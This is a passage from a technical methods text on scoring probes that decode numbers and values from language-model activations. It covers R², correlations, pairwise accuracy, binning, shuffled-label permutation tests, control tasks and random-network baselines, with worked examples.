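| Pearson correlation | How closely the points follow a straight line | Shifting the decoded values or multiplying them by a positive number |
| Rank correlation | How well the two orders agree | Any distortion that keeps the order |
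| Pairwise accuracy | The share of pairs in the right order | Any distortion that keeps the order |
| Classification accuracy | The share of items on the right side of a threshold | Any change that moves no item across the threshold |

The right metric depends on the claim. A claim that birth years can be read from the activations requires $R^2$ or an error in years. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so correlation often suits them better. Pairwise accuracy is the most direct measure for a probe meant to predict which of two options a model will choose.

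### How much R² loses to scale and offset

Let $b$ be the mean decoded value minus the mean true value, and $s$ the standard deviation of the decoded values, both in units of the target's standard deviation. Expanding the squared error gives

$$R^2 = r^2 - (s-r)^2 - b^2$$

The second term is the loss from a wrong scale, and the third is the loss from an offset. With $r = 0.80$, $R^2$ is 0.64 if $s$ is also 0.80 and $b$ is zero. An offset of half a standard deviation lowers it to 0.39, and an offset of two standard deviations to −3.36.

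So $R^2$ can't exceed the squared correlation, and reporting a squared correlation as $R^2$ hides both kinds of error, as well as the correlation's sign. A probe with $r = -0.80$ and $s = 0.80$ largely reverses the order, yet its squared correlation is 0.64, while its $R^2$ is −1.92.

A negative $R^2$ alone is therefore ambiguous. Ruiz and colleagues' median of −3.33 on altered scenes means that the mean squared error was 4.33 times the target's variance. Decoded values unrelated to the target could produce that, and so could otherwise accurate values that were all shifted by two standard deviations. Reporting a correlation next to each $R^2$ helps to separate these cases and takes less computation than refitting the probe. Since $R^2$ has no lower limit, a single terrible result can also dominate an average, which is a good reason to report medians. Ruiz and colleagues plot every score below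 −1 at −1 and mark it with an open symbol.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports that a probe trained on numbers in ordinary notation had an $R^2$ of 0.56 on numbers in scientific notation, and that the reverse transfer gave 0.34. These scores are similarly ambiguous. If the correlation stayed high in the transfer tests, fitting a new slope and intercept would repair most of the loss. If the correlation fell too, the direction the probe learned doesn't work for the other notation.

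Extreme items can distort a Pearson correlation. Suppose the decoded and true values of 99 items each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, and the hundredth item has a value of 10 on both. The Pearson correlation over all 100 items is 0.50, while the rank correlation is 0.03.

That doesn't make rank-based scores more robust in general. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, studied scores for comparing automatic graders of machine translation with human graders. They added artificial errors to the human grades and measured how far each score fell. A single extreme value lowered a Pearson correlation over all translations more than it lowered pairwise accuracy. But when they added random noise to every grade, pairwise accuracy fell more. They consider noise the bigger concern because it is always present, while a researcher can usually spot an outlier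 by looking at the data.

### Converting one score into another

For normally distributed values, the correlation determines the other scores. A geometric picture gives the formula for accuracy. Draw a point from a round two-dimensional normal cloud, and let the decoded and true values be its coordinates along two directions separated by an angle θ. Their correlation is $\cos\theta$. The two coordinates have opposite signs when the point falls into one of two wedges of angle θ, which together make up $\theta/180°$ of the full circle. With both medians at zero, the probe therefore puts an item on the right side of the median with probability

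$$1 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

The same formula gives pairwise accuracy. For two items, the difference in decoded values and the difference in true values are again normal with correlation $r$, and the decoder orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. The rank correlation is $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}$.

| Pearson correlation | R² if calibrated | Rank correlation | Pairwise or median-split accuracy |
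|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The table helps compare papers that report different scores. A probe with 80% accuracy on a median split may be as good as one with an $R^2$ of 0.64. Similarly, a median-split accuracy of 67% and an $R^2$ of 0.25 can describe the same decoded values, although the accuracy sounds better.

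These conversions can fail when the values form clusters, have long tails or cover a limited range. A large mismatch between a reported score and the table is a reason to plot the data.

### Pairs that are close together

Pairwise accuracy depends on which pairs the test contains, so a researcher can raise it just by choosing pairs whose true values are further apart. Suppose each decoded value equals the true one plus an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. A pair whose true values differ by $d$ then comes out in the right order with probability $\Phi(d/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$. This probability is 98% when $d$ is three times σ and 56% when it is a fifth of σ.

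In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, probes with very high $R^2$ still ordered close numbers poorly. The paper decoded the sizes of two numbers in a prompt and used them to decide which was larger. Accuracy began to fall when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and it was no better than guessing when they differed by less than about 15%. The activations contained more precise information about the comparison. A probe trained to decode the ratio of the two numbers from the end of the prompt did better at every distance, and a classifier trained directly on the comparison did better still in four of the seven models. So if two separately decoded values give the wrong order, that doesn't show that the network can't tell which number is larger.

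Pairwise accuracy also gives every pair equal weight, so swapping two nearly identical items counts as much as swapping the best and the worst. Dilanni and Deutsch tested the effect of this by constructing, for each type of translation error, an artificial grader that detected only that type. Under a pairwise accuracy, the graders' scores mostly followed how common their type of error was (a rank correlation of 0.66) and were only weakly related to how severe it was (0.30). With a correlation of score differences, these figures were 0.40 and 0.74.

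If the size of a mistake matters, researchers should report pairwise accuracy separately for small and large gaps.

Scoring pairs also requires a rule for ties. Ratings from 1 to 5 produce many tied pairs, but decoded values have many decimal places and almost never tie. If each pair is scored as "first higher", "second higher" or "tied", the probe will be wrong on almost every tied pair. Dilanni and Deutsch describe tie calibration, which treats small differences between predictions as ties. For a probe, the researcher should choose the cut-off on validation data. *Ties Matter* (2023) recommends looking at ties and ordered pairs separately, because one overall accuracy can hide a failure on whichever kind is rarer.

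When the target comes from a model's choices, the researcher must also decide whether to compare the probe with single choices or with the utilities fitted to them. If a model picks one option over another 60% of the time, a probe that ranks the two correctly still mispredicts 40% of the single choices. The highest possible accuracy against single choices is therefore the probability of the more likely option, averaged over pairs.

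### What binning throws away

Researchers sometimes turn a number into a label, such as "high" or "low", and train a classifier. If the numbers are integers from 0 to 999 and the threshold is 500, decoding 999 as 510 counts as correct, while decoding 499 as 501 counts as an error.

Splitting a normally distributed target at its median gives a binary label that correlates with the original value at $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. Decoded values that correlate at 0.80 with the target therefore correlate at about 0.64 with the label. The split preserves about 64% of the squared correlation, so a study that uses the label needs roughly 1.6 times as many items to detect a weak signal.

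A worse habit is to drop the middle items because their labels seem unclear. The table shows the effect on a single probe with a correlation of 0.80 and normally distributed values. The probe is never refitted, and only the test items change.

| Items kept in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 0.80 |
| Highest and lowest thirds | 0.89 |
| Highest and lowest quarters | 0.93 |

The probe is most likely to misclassify items near the middle, so removing them raises accuracy. Keeping only the outer quarters also raises the correlation, from 0.80 to 0.88. A paper that reports 93% accuracy on "clearly good" and "clearly bad" options may therefore have a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.64, and anyone who uses that probe on ordinary options should expect 80% accuracy.

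The threshold matters too. If only a tenth of the items count as "high", always answering "low" is 90% accurate.

The choice of label-based score can reverse a comparison of probes. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan scored their language-proficiency probes with weighted kappa and macro-F1, which averages a measure of exact matches over the levels. For their smallest Qwen model, on texts from the same corpora as the training texts, a linear regression had the higher kappa (0.682 against 0.660) and a classifier had the higher F1 (0.549 against 0.474). A regression tends to predict close to the right level but not exactly, while a classifier learns to predict the exact level. Both results are valid, but kappa is closer to what most people mean by decoding a magnitude.

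A label does help in some cases. In the betting games of Lee and colleagues, one target was how much a model raised its bet, relative to its balance, after a loss. In the investment game, $R^2$ for this increase was 0.007 with one model and 0.021 with the other, both within two standard errors of zero. Whether the ratio of bet to balance rose at all was still decodable, even for prompt types absent from training. Lee and colleagues attribute the low $R^2$ to the small variation in the target, though a few very large relative increases may also have dominated the squared error. Either way, the data could support the coarser question of whether the ratio rose. A paper that switches to a label for this reason should still report the continuous score.

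### The same error on a wider or narrower range

$R^2$ depends on the spread of the targets, so a mean squared error of 0.2 gives an $R^2$ of 0.80 when the target's variance is 1 and 0.20 when it is 0.25.

This makes $R^2$ a poor way to compare topics, prompts or models whose targets vary by different amounts. In an extreme case from Lee and colleagues, two models played a slot-machine game. When the models chose their own bets, the $R^2$ for betting aggressiveness was 0.167 for one and 0.109 for the other. When every bet was fixed at $10, it was −0.002 and −0.003. Lee and colleagues excluded the fixed-bet condition from their comparison because the target hardly varied there. A reader who saw only the scores might have concluded that choosing freely creates the internal signal.

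Adding extreme items, such as winning the lottery or losing a leg, to a set of everyday purchases raises $R^2$ even if the errors stay the same size. To compare two sets fairly, researchers can report the error in the target's units or select test items so that both sets have about the same spread of target values.

### Which mean belongs in the denominator

$R^2$ compares a probe with a baseline that always predicts the mean target. On held-out data, this could be the mean of the training targets or of the test targets. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines $R^2$ as a comparison of two prediction methods. The simpler method ignores the activations but is still fitted to the training data, so it predicts the training mean. With $n$ training items, its expected squared error is $(n+1)/n$ times the target's variance, because the training mean is itself an estimate.

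The usual formula uses the mean of the values it scores, which the simpler method couldn't have known. Žliobaitė and Tatti (2016), in *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation*, worked out the effect for leave-one-out cross-validation, where each item's prediction comes from all the others. Always predicting the training mean then has an $R^2$ of

$$1 - \left(\frac{n}{n-1}\right)^2$$

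Under leave-one-out cross-validation, a baseline that always predicts the training mean gets an R² of −0.23 with 10 items, −0.02 with 100 and −0.002 with 1,000, if R² is computed against the mean of all items. The difference from zero is negligible for most probing datasets, as long as the training and test items come from the same population.

Whether $R^2$ uses the training mean or the test mean as its baseline matters when a researcher holds out a whole topic or source. Suppose the options in a held-out topic have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, and the training mean is 0. A probe that predicts exactly 1 for every option captures the topic's high average value but none of the differences between its options. Its mean squared error is 0.25, which equals the error of the test-mean baseline, so $R^2$ against that baseline is zero. The training-mean baseline has an error of $1 + 0.25 =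 1.25$, so $R^2$ against it is 0.80.

Hawinkel and colleagues' definition assumes that training and test items have the same expected value, so it doesn't settle which version to use here. The version with the training mean gives credit for predicting the topic's overall level, while the one with the test mean gives credit only for predicting differences within the topic. Researchers should report which version they use. Common software, including scikit-learn, uses the mean of the test values it receives.

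The denominator of $R^2$ is also uncertain. With 100 normally distributed test targets, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 14%. Hawinkel and colleagues point out that the numerator and denominator are computed from the same targets and usually rise and fall together, so the error bar of $R^2$ must include their covariance. The grouped bootstrap includes it automatically.

### Targets that span orders of magnitude

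Zhu and colleagues had equal numbers of entries for every length from two to ten digits. With such data, a nearly useless probe could have a high $R^2$ on the raw scale. If the numbers of each length were evenly spread, a probe that decoded ten-digit numbers exactly and returned zero for everything shorter would have an $R^2$ of about 0.99.

Errors on a logarithmic scale are hard to interpret until they are converted to ratios. An error of 1 in $\log_2$ units is a factor of two, and an error of 0.1 is about 7%. Converting a decoded logarithm back into a number gives the median of the plausible values rather than their mean. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the true number is on average about 27% higher than the converted one, so adding up converted values underestimates the total. Zero has no logarithm, a problem that one of the probes in *Pre-trained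 Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) avoids by adding one to the number before taking the logarithm.

Papers should also make clear which scale an error refers to. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports a median relative error of 2.3% for recovering numbers from its synthetic prompts with one model. If the errors are roughly normal and independent, a probe with that error would correctly order two numbers 10% apart about 98% of the time. Yet the same kind of probe performed at chance on pairs less than 15% apart. The two results would be easier to reconcile if the 2.3% were an error in the logarithm of the number, though the paper describes it as an error in the number itself.

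### The probe that reads only the first digit

The variance of a target can be split into differences between groups and differences within them:

$$\mathrm{var}(y) = \mathrm{var}_{\text{between}} + \mathrm{var}_{\text{within}}$$

The integers from 0 to 999 have a variance of 83,333. The hundreds digit contributes 82,500 of this, the tens digit 825 and the units digit 8. A probe that reads only the hundreds digit, and decodes both 412 and 487 as 449.5, therefore has an $R^2$ of $82{,}500/83{,}333 = 0.990$.

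The probe's other scores are also high, even though it can't order any two numbers within the same hundred. Its correlation is 0.995, and its classification accuracy with a threshold at 500 is 100%. It correctly orders every pair with different hundreds digits, which is about 90% of all pairs. Counting the remaining pairs as ties that are half right gives a pairwise accuracy of 95%, while the formula for normal data would give 97%.

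A useful check is the $R^2$ within groups. If the probe gets every group's average right, then

$$R^2_{\text{within}} = 1 - \frac{1-R^2}{1-\eta^2}$$

where $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. For the first-digit probe this is zero. A probe with an overall $R^2$ of 0.995 would have 0.50 within hundreds. The same arithmetic applies to option values. If differences between topics make up half of the variance, an overall $R^2$ of 0.60 can mean as little as 0.20 within topics.

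Something similar affects the logarithmic targets of Zhu and colleagues. With lengths from two to ten digits, and numbers spread evenly within each length, the number of digits alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.99 on the $\log_2$ scale. They found very high scores from the first layer onwards, but their plot for that layer shows horizontal bands, because the probe gave similar values to numbers of the same length. By layer 10 the decoded values lay close to the true ones. An overall $R^2$ of 0.999 would correspond to about 0.90 within lengths, so a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 can separate a probe that decodes only the number of digits from one that also decodes most of the variation within each length.

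In some models, the number of digits explains only part of the variation in distances between activations. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* tested several possible explanations for these distances and found that the logarithm of the number accounted for 55–63% of their variance and the number of digits for 8–15%.

Squared error is also insensitive to low-order digits, which matter in arithmetic. A probe that guessed the units digit at random and got every other digit right would have an $R^2$ of 0.9998 but decode only 10% of the numbers exactly. A probe that decoded 97% of the numbers exactly, and replaced the hundreds digit with a random wrong one in the other 3%, would have a lower $R^2$ of 0.93.

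Language models can make errors that are large in value but change only one digit. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when a model added several numbers and the answer was 833, it was more likely to produce 633 or 823 than 831. They trained a separate probe for each digit, which placed the digit on a circle so that 9 is next to 0. The probes got every digit right for 91% of held-out numbers in one model and 92% in another. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* likewise recovered integers almost exactly from input embeddings with a wave-shaped probe, which outperformed the linear regression of Zhu and colleagues. So when a linear probe has a high $R^2$ but few exact hits, the activations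 may still encode the exact number in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Machine translation researchers have long known that correlations between group averages can differ from correlations between individual items. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) notes that BLEU, a standard automatic metric, had a correlation with human judgement of more than 0.9 for the average scores of whole translation systems, but less than 0.5 for single sentences.

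Dilanni and Deutsch give an even clearer example. One of the 26 graders in their main comparison was given only the source sentence, so it gave every translation of that sentence the same grade, and its correlation with human grades among those translations was zero. Over all translations, its correlation was 0.262, which put it in 13th place, ahead of BLEU at 0.149, because its grades reflected how hard each source sentence was to translate.

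Their solution is to take the differences between translations of the same sentence, for the automatic and the human grades, and calculate one correlation over all these differences. With equally large groups, this is the same as subtracting each group's mean from both sets of values and correlating what is left. For a probe, the groups could be topics, templates or number lengths. (Birth years grouped by century and cities grouped by country call for the same treatment.)

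The alternative is to calculate a correlation in each group and average the results. This works well only with large groups. In a small group whose items have nearly the same true value, one trivial difference can determine the correlation, which then counts as much as any other group's.

### Pooling across templates and folds

Pooling decoded values from several templates can create a correlation that exists in none of them, or hide one that exists in all of them. Each template below has three items.

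| Case | Template A, true → decoded | Template B, true → decoded | Correlation in each template | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 1→3, 2→2, 3→1 | 7→9, 8→8, 9→7 | −1 | 0.86 |
| Hidden | 1→1, 2→2, 3→3 | 1→7, 2→8, 3→9 | 1 | 0.26 |

In the first case, the probe orders the items exactly backwards within each template, but its pooled $R^2$ is 0.72 because it identifies which template has the larger values. In the second case, it orders the items perfectly within each template, but an offset between templates ruins the pooled score.

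Cross-validation can produce a similar artefact, because each fold's predictions come from a different fitted probe. For example, suppose three items have true values 1, 2 and 3, and each is left out in turn. A probe that has learned nothing and predicts the mean of the other two gives 2.5, 2 and 1.5. These predictions have a correlation of −1 with the true values, because leaving out a higher value lowers the training mean.

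This negative bias is small when folds contain many randomly assigned items, but it can be large when folds hold out whole topics. For example, if five equally large topics account for half of the target's variance, a probe that only predicts the training mean has a pooled correlation of −0.71. A probe with some real ability to order options within topics could easily have a pooled correlation near zero. Zero therefore isn't always the right reference point, and running the same procedure on shuffled targets gives a better one.

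For correlations, the problem can be fixed by calculating them within each fold or template, or by subtracting group means first. Squared errors are safer to add up across folds because they are in the same units whichever probe produced them. Hawinkel and colleagues call this pooling and distinguish it from averaging a separate $R^2$ for each fold. When folds are small, that average can depend heavily on one fold whose targets happen to be close together. A pooled $R^2$ still increases when a probe recognises groups, as the first case in the table shows, so it doesn't replace a within-group score.

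### A minimum report

No single score reveals all these problems, and reporting several takes almost no extra work once the values are decoded. A paper should give $R^2$ (and say which mean it uses), one correlation, the typical error in the target's units, a correlation within groups, and a plot of decoded against true values for the test items. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* does part of this by plotting the mean absolute error next to $R^2$ at every layer.

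For the first-digit probe, the report would look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| R², with the test mean | 0.990 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.995 |
| Root mean squared error | 29 |
| Correlation within hundreds | 0 |
| Plot | Ten flat steps |

The correlation within hundreds is strictly undefined, because the decoded values don't vary there. Dilanni and Deutsch set such cases to zero. This is better than leaving them out of the average, which would raise the score of a probe that fails completely in some groups. The plot should use a different colour for each group, so that offsets between templates and flat stretches within topics are visible.

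## Shuffled labels and made-up targets

Every score should be compared with the score the same analysis would give if the activations were unrelated to the target. This null score is often not zero. The most direct way to find it is the *shuffled-label control*, which repeats the analysis after randomly reassigning the targets.

### The permutation test

A permutation test turns this control into a p-value:

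1. Run the full analysis on the real data and record the score.
2. Put the targets in random order, so that each activation gets some other row's number.
3. Run the full analysis again, including the choice of layer, token position and λ, and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $m$ shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as good as the real one, call this number $b$, and compute

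$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

The added 1 stands for the real data. If the targets were unrelated to the activations, the real order would be one more random order, and its score would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the $m+1$ scores. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p is $1/21$, or about 0.048, and a single shuffle that matches the real score raises p to 0.095. With 999 shuffles, the minimum is 0.001.

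For ridge regression, 999 shuffles take much less computation than 999 separate analyses. The slow step, inverting $A^\top A + \lambda I$, doesn't involve the targets, so a researcher can make the shuffled targets the columns of one matrix and fit them all together at each layer and λ.

Shortening step 3 by reusing the layer and λ that worked best for the real target makes the test too lenient, because only the real score benefits from the selection.

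### Null scores that aren't zero

Suppose we fit an unpenalised probe to 1,000 rows with 500 columns of pure noise. Its $R^2$ on those rows is about $500/999$, or 0.50. On new rows, its decoded values are unrelated to the target but vary about as much as the target. The mean squared error is therefore about twice the target's variance, so $R^2$ is about −1.

Tuning λ separately for each shuffle usually selects a strong penalty, which gives predictions close to the mean and scores just below zero. The shuffles score much lower if they reuse a weak λ that suited the real target, and this exaggerates the gap between the real and shuffled scores.

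A probe can pass the test with a negative $R^2$. With the same 1,000 rows and 500 columns, if a real linear relationship explains 35% of the target's variance, an unpenalised probe will have a held-out $R^2$ of about −0.3. The p-value will be small because −0.3 is far above the null of −1, but the probe is still less accurate than always predicting the mean.

The null correlation can also be far from zero. Leave-one-out predictions of the training mean correlate at exactly −1 with the target for any number of items, as in the earlier three-item example. When shuffled runs end up with very strong penalties, their predictions are close to these training means, so a correlation of zero with the real labels could exceed nearly all the shuffled correlations.

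With many rows and few predictors, the null $R^2$ is close to zero. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, gave models prompts with five example pairs, such as countries and their capitals. They reduced the activations to 30 principal components. For each layer and component, they predicted the value at the second word of a pair (the answer) from the values at the first word and the separator. Each regression had 1,000 rows, and they averaged the three highest $R^2$ values over all layers and components.

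Across six models and six tasks, this average was between 0.65 and 0.99 with the real answers and 0.01 or 0.02 with shuffled ones. A regression on two useless predictors would have an average $R^2$ of only 0.002 on the 1,000 rows used to fit it. But the three highest $R^2$ values from 1,000 independent fits would average about 0.013, so picking the best layers and components can explain the shuffled scores.

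### The best layer needs a best-layer null

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained classifiers to detect wrong answers to medical exam questions. They rewrote the questions in four styles, trained on the textbook style, and tested on all four. For each model and style, they reported the layer with the highest test AUROC.

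When they shuffled the training labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, and they concluded that the probes were detecting correctness. The real scores come from the best layer, though, so the shuffled scores should too. With shuffled labels, the best-layer AUROC averaged between 0.539 and 0.578 for the four styles, and the highest single value was 0.622, for Gemma-3-4B on questions written as a patient would write them.

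These values are about what chance would produce. With 100 correct and 100 wrong statements, a random AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of 16 independent layers would average 0.57.

The conclusion holds for the textbook style, where the four models scored between 0.733 and 0.802 with real labels and between 0.509 and 0.562 with shuffled ones. A weaker result, such as an AUROC of 0.60 on clinical notes, would have been less secure. It would be well above 0.488 but below the 0.612 that Llama-3-8B reached on those notes with shuffled labels. Mishra and colleagues also report only one shuffled value for each model and style, which allows a rough comparison but not a p-value.

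### What to shuffle

In the earlier example of 500 options with ten paraphrases each, a random split lets a probe score well by memorising options. Shuffling the targets across all 5,000 rows hides this leak, because each option's ten paraphrases then have unrelated targets and memorising the option no longer helps. The shuffled score is near zero, which makes the real score look trustworthy.

The alternative is to shuffle the 500 values among the options, so that all ten paraphrases of an option get the same wrong number. A probe that memorises options can still predict these numbers, so a high score reveals the leak. The table shows the null $R^2$ for a probe with a well-chosen penalty.

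| What the researcher shuffles | Random split of rows | Split that keeps each option together |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | About 0 | About 0 |
| Whole options | High, up to 1 | About 0 |

The shuffle has to come before the split. If a researcher shuffles only the training targets, an option's test rows keep their true value. Memorising the option's wrong training value then doesn't raise the test score, so the shuffle doesn't reveal the leak between training and test rows. Mishra and colleagues shuffled only the training labels, but their split kept all statements about a fact together, so it had no such leak.

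Whole options are also the right unit to shuffle when the split is already sound. Suppose the test set has 100 new options with ten paraphrases each, and the probe decodes nearly the same value for all ten paraphrases of an option. Shuffling rows gives null correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.03, as if there were 1,000 independent items, while shuffling options gives a standard deviation of about 0.10. An observed correlation of 0.10 is therefore about three standard deviations from zero if we shuffle rows, but only about one if we shuffle options.

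A restricted shuffle tests a narrower question by exchanging targets only between similar items. If we shuffle values within each topic, the topic averages stay the same, so the null score includes whatever the probe gains from recognising topics. If topics account for half of the target's variance, a probe that recognises them will have an $R^2$ of about 0.50 on the shuffled values, and we should compare a real $R^2$ of 0.60 with that score.

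He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Learning to Read Out* on the weights that turn a language model's last activation into a score for each possible next token. They trained classifiers to recognise categories of words, such as nouns for animals, from each token's weights. Frequent or short words might be easy to pick out whatever they mean, so in one control they shuffled the category labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length and other such properties. Any accuracy above that control must come from something other than these properties.

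Lee and Vijayan's regressions could also use a restricted shuffle. The five pairs in each prompt come at different positions, and if the activations of all three tokens change with position, $R^2$ could be high for reasons unrelated to countries and capitals. Shuffling all 1,000 answers destroys this pattern, so it can't rule out position as the cause of a high $R^2$. Shuffling only among the 200 answers at the same place in the prompt preserves the pattern, so it could rule this out.

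The bins for a restricted shuffle shouldn't be too wide or too narrow. If a bin covers prompts of 10 to 100 tokens, length can still predict the target within it, and the shuffle destroys that relationship too. If most bins contain a single item, most targets never move, and even a strong unshuffled result will score barely above the null.

Target values often change slowly from one position in a text to the next, so shuffling single positions makes the null distribution too narrow, for the same reason as shuffling paraphrases. A circular shift instead moves the whole series along by a random number of positions and wraps the end around to the start. This keeps the series smooth but breaks its link to the activations. He et al. applied circular shifts to measures of how the weights changed during training.

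### What a small p-value means

If a real score beats the shuffled ones, the activations and the target are related beyond chance, but the test doesn't show which feature of the input is responsible. In the example of integers from 0 to 999, the probe that reads only the hundreds digit would beat all 999 shuffles, giving a p of 0.001, although it can't order two numbers in the same hundred. Shuffling within hundreds would reveal this limitation, because the probe would have an $R^2$ of 0.99 on the shuffled numbers as well.

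A small p-value doesn't mean the relationship is strong. With 1,000 independent test items, a correlation of 0.10 has a p-value of about 0.002, but the decoded values explain at most 1% of the target's variance.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffling whole items can also measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed this idea for part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. In their *control task*, each distinct word gets one random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. Since the tags are random, a probe can solve the task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

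*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

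The four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large network can memorise far more than the others. Dropout, a popular way to restrain neural networks by randomly switching off some of their inputs, didn't reliably reduce memorisation.

A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use it to guess the tag.

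For a continuous target, the researcher gives each item a random number, uses it for all the item's rows, and subtracts the $R^2$ for these control targets from the $R^2$ for the real ones. Permuting the real values among the items is the simplest way to get the random numbers, because it leaves the distribution unchanged. Several assignments are better than one, since a single assignment can be unusually easy or hard to decode by chance.

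No probe can predict the random number assigned to an item it has never seen, so the expected control $R^2$ can't exceed the share of test rows whose items appear in the training data. If that share is 90%, the highest expected control $R^2$ is 0.90. If the split puts all of an item's rows on the same side, the maximum is zero, and selectivity equals the real $R^2$. Control tasks are therefore most useful when items appear on both sides of the split, for example when a researcher holds out templates but trains on every item.

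The control score also depends on the number of items, so scores from datasets of different sizes are not comparable. A linear probe with 4,096 columns can usually fit random values for 500 items exactly. With 50,000 items, it could account for only about 8% of the variance in the random values, even on the training rows.

The term "control task" is now used more loosely. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, but doesn't mention that all occurrences of a word share one label. A researcher who follows that description and gives every row its own random label is doing an ordinary row shuffle, which can't measure how well a probe memorises items.

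### A random number of the right length

Zhu and colleagues used an early version of this control for numbers. Each of their addition questions contained two numbers of equal length. For each question, they also generated a random number of the same length that never appeared in the prompt, and trained probes to decode it. Probes had consistently lower squared error on the numbers in the prompt than on the random ones.

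This control resembles a shuffle within length bins more than it resembles Hewitt and Liang's control task, because each question gets a new random number and there is nothing to memorise. Its null $R^2$ is also about 0.99, because the number of digits predicts the random numbers just as well as it predicts the real ones. Comparing squared errors, as Zhu and colleagues did, makes the difference easier to see. A probe that decodes only the number of digits would have a mean squared error of about 0.72, or a typical error of a factor of 1.8.

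The comparison may be somewhat too favourable to the real numbers, because Zhu and colleagues used the same λ of 0.1 for all probes. With 7,200 training rows and 4,096 columns for Llama-2-7B, if that λ is too weak to have much effect, the control probe fits a lot of noise and its error rises to about 1.7. A control probe with its own λ would have a lower error and be harder to beat.

The experiment has a second control that doesn't use invented numbers. At positions before the second number appears in the prompt, the activations can contain its length, which is the same as the first number's, but not its value. Probes for the second number did about as well at those positions as probes for the random number.

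### The case against control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to the reasoning behind selectivity. Hewitt and Liang ask whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode a property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn the task only if the activations contain the necessary information. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the target. Every probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex that probe is.

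Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the control task itself. It always gives a word the same tag, whereas in real language "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the task is therefore a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Preferring selective probes then means preferring probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorising, since knowing a language involves a great deal of it.

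They point out that, under their definition, if every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about a word's part of speech as the sentence does. The same is true of the three-digit integers, whose digits fully determine the target before the network computes anything. Measuring mutual information would then teach us something about the language or the numbers, but nothing about the network.

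Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge another reading of Hewitt and Liang's work, in which the network makes information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. Most studies that decode magnitudes make this kind of claim when they say that a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover the number. The claim requires a restricted probe, and it is reasonable to check how much that probe can memorise.

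*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses prompts to make a language model name parts of speech. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, so by selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison. Other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions whether success on random tags reflects only the probe. If a network represents word identity clearly, any lookup table is easier to learn from its activations, so a high control score may partly reflect the activations themselves.

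*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces selectivity with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising a random tag for every word takes many bits even if the final accuracy is high. The paper also reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't need careful tuning of probes. For a continuous target, the researcher would have to decide how precisely to transmit each number.

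When the target is a magnitude, testing a probe on new items resolves much of the concern about memorisation. A network can produce a person's birth year only if it memorised the year during its own training, and researchers want to decode that knowledge. They have no interest in what the probe memorised about the people in its training data, which doesn't help it decode anyone else's birth year.

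## Random-network baselines

A probe that predicts well on new items has done more than memorise its targets, but the network's training may not have contributed to the probe's score. To check, researchers fit the same probe to the activations of a network with the same architecture but random initial weights. This *random-network baseline* often scores surprisingly well.

### Why random weights keep so much

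An untrained layer computes a fixed but randomly chosen function of its input. A wide layer rarely maps two different inputs to the same vector, and a weighted sum of many random functions can approximate many other functions, including the target.

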